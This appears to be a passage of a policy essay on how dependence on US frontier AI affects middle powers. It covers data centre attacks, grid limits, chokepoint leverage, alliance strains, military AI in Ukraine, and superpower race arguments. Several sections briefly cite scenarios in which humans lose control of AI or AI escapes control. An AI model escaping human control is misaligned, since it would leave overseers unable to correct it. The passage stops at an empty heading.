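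The Emirates are redesigning their planned five-gigawatt AI campus in response to Iranian attacks. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the single site will probably become a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the company in charge, says work is going as planned. The first phase is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

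Spreading out the sites protects inference better than training, because a training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. Brookings adds that hardening is expensive and may not stop a long attack by cheap drones or protect the power supply. The danger may also deter customers. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that well over a year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected fifth of the campus.

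The risk to other host countries depends on who might attack them and whose armed forces use their data centres. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes rapid building in Sweden, Norway and Finland, including an 840-megawatt Google campus. Nobody has bombed a data centre there, but after the Gulf strikes, Nordic governments can hardly assume that Russia would spare one in a war. In peacetime, spying is a more likely problem than bombing. Lawfare warns that companies choosing a shared site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could lose more through theft than they save.

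### Power and grid connections

Electricity limits AI even where chips are available. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice what they use now (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, and AI-focused sites' use rose by 50% (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Total electricity demand grew by 3% that year, according to Modern Power Systems.

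Many planned data centres are still waiting for a grid connection. These delays, along with shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, are constraining AI's expansion, according to Modern Power Systems. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar plants and storage as well as data centres, are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

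Delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid can hold back a dependent state as much as an export control, but its own government can do something about them. A small country that connects many data centres takes on a different risk. Data centres used over a fifth of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If power ran short in a cold winter, a government in that position would have to choose between supplying homes and supplying computers that mostly serve foreigners, and its contracts might limit that choice.

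### Whether chokepoint states can use their power

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control supplies that American AI companies need. Japan mainly supplies chipmaking materials, including most of the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. If the United States cut one of these countries off from frontier models, that country could in theory retaliate by withholding its exports.

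Such a threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm these countries so much. North American customers provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025. ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so an American order could stop it from making them. All four countries also rely on the United States for their defence, Taiwan most of all.

Cutting off chip supplies would also take effect more slowly than cutting off AI services. Washington can stop a model service within hours, as it did in June 2026, whereas American companies could use their installed chips for years after TSMC stopped selling them more. Withholding South Korean memory would have a faster effect, since Nvidia needs a steady supply for every new processor and the American company Micron makes only about a fifth of the total. Even then, the United States would lose growth,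 while an American cutoff would deprive South Korea of a service it was already using.

Past attempts to use control over supplies as leverage have had mixed results. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa was a small customer that could do little in return. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running on stocks and supplies from other sources, their government paid for domestic alternatives, and Japanese exporters lost sales.

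In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, simple chips. China then blocked exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of those chips, and European carmakers ran short within weeks. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which has a monopoly on the chip industry's most complex machines, but this did not protect the country from the shortage.

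These countries have used their chokepoints most effectively with American support. Since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, largely at Washington's urging. These cases provide little evidence of whether they could use the same power against the United States. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models made no exception for any of the four countries.

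Smaller threats are easier to believe. A government could delay an export licence, or ask a company to serve domestic customers first, and stop once it got what it wanted. The four allies would also benefit from acting together, because the United States would find it harder to punish all of them at once than to single out one. Joint action would add little to the damage, since any one of them could hold up most of the supply chain alone.

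A complete cut-off becomes more plausible if the United States has already withdrawn its protection. A Taiwanese or South Korean government that no longer expected American military help would have much less to lose by stopping exports.

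## How AI strains relations between allies

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and many other states rely on the United States for both their defence and frontier AI models. A dispute over AI access can therefore become one about whether they can count on their most powerful ally at all.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, analysed two fears that come with any alliance. One is abandonment, in which an ally breaks its promises, for example by staying out of a war it had agreed to join. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share.

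Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A state that supports its ally firmly may encourage the ally to act more aggressively, while a state that holds its ally back may give it a reason to leave (Peh, Park and Paik 2026).

When one ally supplies AI to another, abandonment would mean that the supplier cuts off a model, or withholds a new one, when its partner needs it. Entrapment would mean that the partner has to join the supplier's rivalries to keep its access. The Netherlands risks Chinese retaliation when it restricts sales of chipmaking machines at Washington's urging. The Gulf states suffered greater harm in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres on their territory in a war they had not started.

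Snyder used "abandonment" only for breaking a specific obligation. By that standard, the United States did not abandon any ally when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, because it had never promised its allies those models. NATO's founding treaty obliges members to help one another against an armed attack, but it does not mention software. An ally therefore has a much weaker claim to a model than to military help, even if it needs the model to fight off an attack.

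There is little evidence on entrapment, and most of it concerns great powers. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States went to war for an ally emboldened by the US commitment. The United States has also limited the danger by attaching conditions to its alliances. A small state like Bahrain can rarely dictate conditions to a superpower, so the US record is not good evidence that Bahrain is safe from entrapment.

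### How Britain lost and regained early access

Leading developers have let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models before release, but only voluntarily. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

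News of the request came out two days after Donald Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. Seventeen days later, the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relies on The Telegraph.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. This gave the United States good reason to repair its own systems before anyone else, including its allies, got the model. But Britain also has systems to repair, and any delay in testing leaves it less time to do so before the model becomes more widely available.

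Britain got its access back without publicly giving up its disagreements with Washington. Trump thinks AI developers should largely police themselves, but Narayan was about to give a speech arguing that they could not be left to do so, and Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. This is some evidence against the fear that allies must stay quiet to keep their access, although outsiders do not know what Narayan offered in private.

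Other allies may not fare as well as Britain, which has an unusually close intelligence relationship with the United States and a testing institute whose work is useful to American developers. Portugal, for example, would have much less to bargain with.

### Why promises of access are hard to believe

After the June order, allied governments wanted assurances. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that month's G7 summit in France, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies. An American programme with the same label now gives selected companies early access, but outsiders have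 struggled to understand how it works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Even a clear promise is uncertain, because a different government may have to keep it. A president might sincerely promise access in 2027, but a successor in 2030 might face a crisis, a more dangerous model and a public that wants access to it restricted.

Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would continue full nuclear collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died the next year, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, passed a law that stopped the collaboration. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958.

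Small annual risks also add up. If an ally believes there is a hypothetical 10% chance each year that Washington will restrict its access to AI, the chance of at least one restriction over the ten-year life of a hospital computer system is about 65%. A promise of access that seems good enough for this year's budget may therefore be too weak for a long investment.

The legal form of a promise has some effect on how easily a president can break it. A new president can drop an informal understanding at once. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. A law limiting the government's export powers would be harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal it alone. But Congress would probably insist on an exception for national security emergencies, which is when an ally would most need the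 promise. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that promises about AI are even less credible than promises about satellites, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors.

Washington may also prefer to keep its commitments vague. Snyder observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. An ally unsure of getting the next model has a reason to make concessions in other disputes. When the government lifted the June controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which adds that the White House now judges partners by how they can help it win the AI race.

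Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Chatham House recommends written agreements that specify when either side may suspend the arrangement. None of these measures would stop a determined president from cutting off access, but a notice period would help a lot. In June, users lost access without warning. With sixty days' notice, a cyber defence team could test and install another model. Compensation would help less, because money paid a year later does not protect a network under attack.

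The United States could make its firmest promise of continued access by letting an ally hold a copy of a closed model in a data centre the ally controlled. A later American government could refuse to supply the next version but could not switch off the existing one. Developers would have strong reasons to refuse, since they would have to worry about the theft of every extra copy. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country stealing their models (quoted in Butcher).

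The United States does not rely on suppliers' promises for its own defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### GPS and Galileo

The American military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately blurred the civilian signal, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. The Clinton administration had promised in 1996 to end this within ten years. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to blur the signal. With those satellites, users would no longer have to rely on the government's promise not to blur it, although the government could still jam civilian signals in a particular region.

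European governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, despite objections from the Pentagon. It began offering services in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will duplicate a vital service that one state controls, because that state's assurances are never fully credible. This probably oversimplifies the case of Galileo, since Europe also wanted the industry and jobs. Still, Europe paid to protect itself against a withdrawal of service that it had never experienced, and with AI such a withdrawal has already happened.

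The dispute over Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, did little lasting damage to the transatlantic alliance. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to make the two systems' signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. An ally can build its own alternative without planning to leave the alliance.

Building a second frontier AI developer would be much harder than building Galileo. A navigation satellite stays useful for more than a decade, while a leading model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Europe could build Galileo and then pay to maintain it, but to stay at the AI frontier it would have to keep increasing its spending.

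The United States can cut off a single ally's access to American AI models more easily than its access to GPS. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, so Washington cannot deny the signal to Danish farmers while serving Swedish ones a few kilometres away. A company that sells access to a model through user accounts can block customers in one country and keep serving those in another. But an AI cut-off would probably do less damage to a country that has prepared, because it could fall back on an open-weight model, whereas a country without GPS in 2002 had no good substitute.

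### Pressure from an ally

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025*, published in December 2025, describes American economic and technological strength as "instruments of power, also against allies and partners". It cites threats of high tariffs and says military force, even against allies, is no longer out of the question. It also finds that distrust between traditional partners is growing and that more states are restricting joint research, investment and the sharing of military technology.

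This is a remarkable judgement from the military intelligence service of a founding NATO member. But Denmark's experience has been unusually bad, because Trump has repeatedly demanded Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. The assessment also predates the June 2026 order, and its chapter on the great powers mentions AI only as a field in which the United States and China compete. It supports the general claim that Washington uses technology as leverage over allies, but does not show that Washington had already used AI models this way.

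In October 2025 the heads of the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service has since become more worried about Russia. Its *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (2026), dated 24 September, describes a low but growing risk of a limited Russian attack on a NATO country that borders Russia. Such a threat makes American protection more valuable and American demands harder to refuse. In its 2025 assessment, the service expected uncertainty about the American role to make Russia more willing to step up sabotage and cyberattacks.

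Some American pressure has targeted allies' laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December his administration paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, over wider trade disagreements. Unlike most trade disputes, a threat to withhold chips until a parliament changes a law is a national security matter, because it is an attempt to control another state's decisions.

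The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted the clearest conditions on access, including the limits on cooperation with China that came with its AI campus. It had begun to cut its Chinese ties earlier. By early 2024 G42, which is building the campus, had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and was removing equipment made by China's Huawei. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42.

Chatham House regards the UAE as a valued partner rather than a vassal, because the UAE used its money, energy and location to win concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski put its AI investment at home and abroad at about $148 billion since early 2024, which hardly any other dependent state could match. The concessions brought the UAE hardware and investment but did not guarantee access to models, and it was not exempt from the June order, which covered all foreign nationals.

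Washington has also used its control of supplies to change what allies buy. In 2019 and early 2020, American officials warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei equipment in their mobile networks. Britain allowed Huawei a limited role anyway. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips, which made its future products less dependable, and in July Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The chip restrictions, unlike the earlier warnings, seem to have changed Britain's policy.

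### Working together with unequal AI

In March 2025, after a public row between the American and Ukrainian presidents, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a satellite imagery service that Maxar ran for the American government. Ukraine is a partner rather than a treaty ally, but the case shows that Washington can cut off one country's access to a commercial intelligence tool during a war.

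Differences in AI capability can strain an alliance even when no ally deliberately withholds anything. Suppose American and Danish officers are watching ships in the Baltic Sea, and an American model predicts that a tanker will probably cut an undersea cable within the hour. The nearest warship is Danish, so Denmark would have to board the tanker and answer for any mistake. The Danes have an older model, which does not flag the tanker, and the Americans cannot fully explain the warning because their model drew on secret sources.

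The Danish minister can trust the warning or wait for more evidence. If Denmark boards the wrong ship because of a warning it could not check, it may face a confrontation with Russia, which would be a form of entrapment. If it waits too often, American commanders may start acting without it. Denmark would then have less influence over operations near its own coast, even though the United States had broken no promise.

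Giving both countries the same model would reduce the delay, but it would also make their analysis less independent. Intelligence services value an ally's opinion partly because the ally might notice their mistakes. If Danish and American analysts ask the same model the same question, they may both get the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation.

Allies have worked across technological gaps before. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, some allied aircraft lacked compatible secure radios, so crews sometimes had to use channels that the Serbs could overhear. The campaign still succeeded, with the United States doing much of the most demanding work. Unequal AI capabilities may similarly leave an alliance able to act but make its weaker members less useful and less able to object.

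Stanciuc reports that American agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as cyber defence, while most allies at first had no access to it. This gap endangers the United States too, because hackers who break into a poorly defended ministry in one NATO country may find documents that belong to all the members. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to give allies defensive tools early, although that reason is weaker for tools that are equally good at attack.

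### What Washington needs from its allies

Those who think the danger is overstated argue that allies depend on each other, which holds an alliance together. Snyder noted that the stronger member of an unequal alliance depends little on its partners for defence but has a strategic interest in keeping them away from its rival. The United States could manage without Danish AI, but it would lose influence and security if Denmark's government relied on Chinese AI services.

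Allies also supply things American developers need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists chip suppliers in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap energy in Canada, France and Scandinavia. It argues that these resources give allies leverage, and that allies would prefer to use it to join an American-led project. American developers also want to keep their foreign revenue.

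The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Britain regained early access within weeks. But in both cases Washington acted first and dealt with its allies' complaints afterwards. Mutual dependence seems to shorten cut-offs but not prevent them. It also protects a country only to the extent that Washington needs it, so most countries are not protected.

### What turning to China would cost

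AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States guards its best models while China, a few months behind, offers cheaper ones on generous terms. Other countries would have to choose between paying more to stay at the frontier and aligning with China for less. Those that chose China might regret it if the American models they had given up suddenly became essential to security. This resembles the situation in 2026, when the US government restricted several new American models and Chinese developers released strong open-weight ones.

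Full alignment with China would be a very bad choice for a European ally. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service reports that most of the sanctioned goods Russia uses in its war against Ukraine come from China, and that China runs an extensive cyber espionage programme. Chatham House warns that aligning with one superpower cuts a country off from technologies, markets and partnerships that the rival bloc controls. A NATO member that aligned with China would risk losing American chips, intelligence and military protection. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it could not easily replace the chips.

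China also punishes partners. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021, Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. A country that turned to China to escape American pressure could face similar pressure from a government it knows less well.

Countries such as Kenya and Brazil have less to lose, because they have no American defence guarantee comparable to NATO's. The Danish service says strategic agreements with China have become a viable option for many countries outside the West. These countries can also buy from both sides, although Chatham House warns that this may make each side suspicious.

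Running a downloaded Chinese model on domestic computers is a much smaller step than aligning with China, but Washington may not treat it that way. In July 2026, amid reports that the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it asked them to distinguish between a service that a Chinese company operates and a published model that someone else runs domestically. If Washington rejects that distinction, an ally that keeps Chinese models as insurance against American withdrawal could provoke a dispute with the United States. Allies therefore have a reason to download the models they might need before any restrictions take effect.

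## Falling behind militarily

A country that doubts its allies has to rely more on its own armed forces, but AI may also leave those forces at a disadvantage. People who warn about this often mix up three claims. The first is that a regional rival may adopt military AI faster. The second is that an ally's forces may become too advanced to fight alongside, although allies have so far worked around such gaps, as they did over Kosovo. The third is that the United States or China may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning superiority that no other state can resist.

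A government can respond to a faster rival by changing its military spending and training, but it can do very little alone about a superpower that no country can resist. The war in Ukraine has provided a good deal of evidence about how armies adopt new technology, while the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage rests almost entirely on argument.

### What AI has changed on the battlefield

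Much of the AI on Ukrainian drones is quite simple. In terminal guidance, for example, a pilot picks a target on a screen, and software on the drone keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. The software doesn't need a frontier model, and because it runs on a small computer inside the drone, no foreign company can switch it off in flight.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. But the figures don't come from a controlled trial. Crews may save their better drones for clear days and easy targets, which would raise the hit rate even if the guidance had no effect. A fair test would give the same crews identical drones, switch on the guidance for a random half, and count every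 launch. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published results from such a test.

The evidence about drones in general is better. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Drones still accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Very little of this was due to AI, since by Bondar's count only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had it. Both armies also get round jamming without AI by controlling drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds as the drone flies.

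Elsewhere, armies have used AI mainly to choose targets faster. In 2024, Georgetown University researchers reported that an American headquarters using the Maven targeting software needed about 20 people for work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison came from exercises, where the headquarters faced no jamming or shelling. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers who checked a sample found it wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army disputed this and said it did not use AI to identify terrorists.

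Both cases are evidence that AI can produce targets quickly, but they don't show whether the army won more battles as a result. If Lavender's reported error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

### Why organisation matters as much as equipment

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that some armies gain more than others from the same invention because adopting it takes both money and changes in how an organisation trains, promotes people and fights. Rich states can quickly adopt an expensive innovation that fits their existing habits. Old and successful armed forces may be slow to adopt one that requires a lot of reorganisation, even if they can easily afford it.

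In 1940, for example, France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, and some of France's were better armed. But Germany concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks.

Small drones are cheap, so organisation is probably the bigger obstacle to using them well. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy in a NATO exercise in Estonia the previous year, "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other mock strikes in half a day. The NATO troops belonged to much richer armies, but many moved around without hiding their vehicles or tents. One exercise cannot show how a war would go, but this one suggests that buying the same drones would not have given those troops the Ukrainians' skill.

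*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mission command means letting junior officers decide how to carry out their orders, which helps when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. A small army can practise this without advanced AI. An army whose officers are used to waiting for permission will find mission command hard to learn during a war, whatever software it has.

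### Russia and its Chinese suppliers

Russia is the regional rival for much of Europe. According to the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, Russia made at least 50,000 short-range drones and 5,000 long-range drones in 2023, and at least two million short-range drones and 35,000 long-range drones in 2025. The service expects Russia's defence industry to keep outproducing Europe's in the coming years.

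Russia could not do this alone. China has supplied it with drones, key weapon components and the machinery to make more. About half of Russia's imports now come from China, up from roughly a quarter before the war. Chinese companies and Russian universities also run joint training in drone and aerospace technology. In return, Russia shares what it learns in battle, including how to counter Western equipment. Taiwan or Japan may therefore face Chinese forces that have learned from Russia's war.

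Export controls that can slow the construction of a frontier AI cluster do much less to stop a rival from putting AI on a drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone called the V2U, which uses AI to find targets, contained a Chinese minicomputer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Such modules are far too weak to fall under the export rules on AI data centres. Sanctions ban their sale to Russia, but they are small, cheap and easy to resell.

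China's role also gives it influence over the war. Ukraine's drone makers use many Chinese parts too, and in May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said China had stopped selling a popular camera drone to Ukraine but not to Russia. China says it arms neither side. If China cut off Russia, Russian drone production would probably suffer badly, but the Danish service thinks China benefits from a conflict that keeps American attention on Europe.

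Russia has increased its production of short-range drones fortyfold but has not won the war. In December 2025 the Danish service expected neither side to make significant advances in 2026. One likely reason is that both armies have adapted to drones and to each other. A country that has not adapted would be in more danger. Estonia or Moldova should therefore probably worry less about Russia's best AI than about how their own soldiers would cope with ordinary drones in the first week of a war.

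### The argument that one superpower could win outright

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from late 2025, predicts what happens if AI advances quickly and no international agreement restrains it. It concludes that the safety of middle powers would depend on events they cannot control. The argument has six premises:

1. Access to AI capabilities comes to outweigh every other source of national power.
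2. Once AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing.
3. A large enough lead gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
4. Without an agreement, the superpowers will race for that advantage.
5. The race ends with a laggard attacking the leader, with humans losing control of AI, or with one superpower dominant.
6. Middle powers can neither compete in the race nor make the superpowers stop.

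A middle power could still ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before its rival, keep control of it, avoid a catastrophic war, and then choose to respect its ally's independence. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps were 60%, 80%, 90% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier ones went well, the wager would succeed about 35% of the time.

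Neither relying on a patron nor staying neutral would protect a country from a runaway AI or a nuclear war. Choosing a patron mainly affects who wins and how the winner treats the country afterwards, so it can be better than the alternatives even when it is a poor bet.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which events up to December 2026 do not yet support. In cyber tests, open-weight models have stayed roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so the leaders' advantage has not been growing. But the premise is about what happens once people no longer direct much of AI research, which they still do. The paper accepts that if progress levels off before then, the future becomes much harder to predict.

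Theft of AI models could also keep the race close. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states able to steal the leaders' models would be limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run them. Theft would therefore help China far more than states with less computing power, such as Belgium.

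Analysts disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast that a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI to generations of fighter aircraft, where a small modern fleet can beat a larger old one. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because AI, unlike a new aircraft, still has to be turned into a weapon. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Horowitz described the same organisational obstacles. They would slow a cyberattack much less, since software doesn't need a factory.

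Most countries could not defeat a superpower today. Portugal or Kenya would lose a war against the United States with or without AI. Their protection comes from the losses and expense an invader would face, and from the chance that other powerful states might object. If one superpower gained a decisive advantage over the other, smaller states would lose this second protection, even if their own armed forces were as strong as before.

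The prediction that the superpowers will race may also be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a state values winning at 100 and losing control of its AI at minus 1,000, and expects to win if it keeps control. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5%, racing has an expected value of 45. At 20%, the value is minus 120, and the state would be better off if everyone stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue similarly that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of supremacy, but it adds that competition still dominates in practice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race make it self-defeating, because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control.

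It is unclear whether both superpowers are racing for military dominance. According to AI Frontiers, each is internally divided over whether the competition will end in such dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Middle powers still have some influence. Even Forethought, a research group that expects American superintelligence to leave these countries far behind, thinks they can bargain while the United States still needs their help to beat China. A government that waits for proof of a decisive advantage will probably have little left to offer.

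### Whether superpowers would attack each other first

The paper predicts that a state that is falling behind will strike if it can see that it is about to lose permanently. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives several reasons to doubt this. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and neither would have an obvious threshold for acting. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.

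There are still reasons to worry. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Brundage thinks the usual reassurances are weaker with AI because the balance of power could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines, treaties and shared ideas about deterrence.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared three scenarios and judged war unlikely. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This may be worse for middle powers. In 1981 Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in its region, bombed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce a bomb. A superpower might hesitate to bomb data centres in China,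 which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but worry less about sabotaging a promising late-stage project in a country that could not retaliate in this way.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would make a country impossible to resist. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but has missiles that make invading it extremely dangerous. That protection lasts only if some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack. Small nuclear powers have far fewer places to hide their weapons than large ones, which spread them across many submarines, trucks, silos and aircraft. Britain puts all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and usually only one of the submarines is on patrol.

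AI could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Radar satellites can capture images of roads at night and through cloud, and software can check every image for a launcher much faster than people can. The software could also learn patterns, such as which fuel trucks travel with the launchers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and computing were already making mobile missiles easier to find. At sea, a navy could deploy large numbers of uncrewed listening craft and use AI to pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of waves, whales and cargo ships.

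But software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Seawater blocks radar almost at once and light within a few hundred metres, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Detections also go out of date. A day after being detected, a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of open sea, an area larger than Greece.

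Mobile launchers on land have been hard to destroy even after firing revealed their position. During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircrews saw 42 Iraqi missile launches from the air but located the launcher precisely enough to drop bombs only eight times. The US Air Force's later survey did not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors are far better now, but crews can still hide launchers in tunnels.

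The attacker also has to destroy everything at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and these chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of destroying them all. At 99% each, that rises to 82%. Assuming independence may overstate the defender's odds, because software that learned one telltale sign might find every launcher. It may also understate them, because one good decoy might fool the software every time.

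Fearon stresses that nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Thousands of steps would have to work together the first time, and a leader could not trust an AI's estimate of the odds of success. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so much data from different sensors may be impossible for any computer. Cheap decoys make this harder, and AI can help design them.

This argument is convincing for states with large, varied forces, but Fearon limits his conclusion to states whose nuclear weapons are well placed to survive. He mentions that the United States, Russia and China could hide missile submarines in large lakes if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans. Britain has no such lake, and an attacker searching for its patrol needs to find only one boat. North Korea has more launchers, but they are in a small country that its enemies watch closely from nearby.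 Neither force looks easy to eliminate with current technology, but both have less redundancy than the American or Russian force.

Aircraft are the easiest part of a nuclear force to attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia on trucks and flew them at bombers parked in the open, including some that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. Ukraine said that AI took over when drones lost their signal, but pilots flew most of the attack remotely. The attack depended more on planning and cheap equipment than on advanced AI.

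Fear of a disarming strike may be more dangerous than the strike itself. A small nuclear power that suspects an enemy can find its missiles has a reason to launch early in a crisis or to let officers or machines launch if they lose contact with the capital. Rendall and colleagues point out that weaker states may find automation attractive and that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose. Non-nuclear neighbours of Pakistan or North Korea would share the danger. More decoys and a second submarine on patrol would reduce the danger by giving leaders more time to decide.

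### What the Geneva talks offer smaller states

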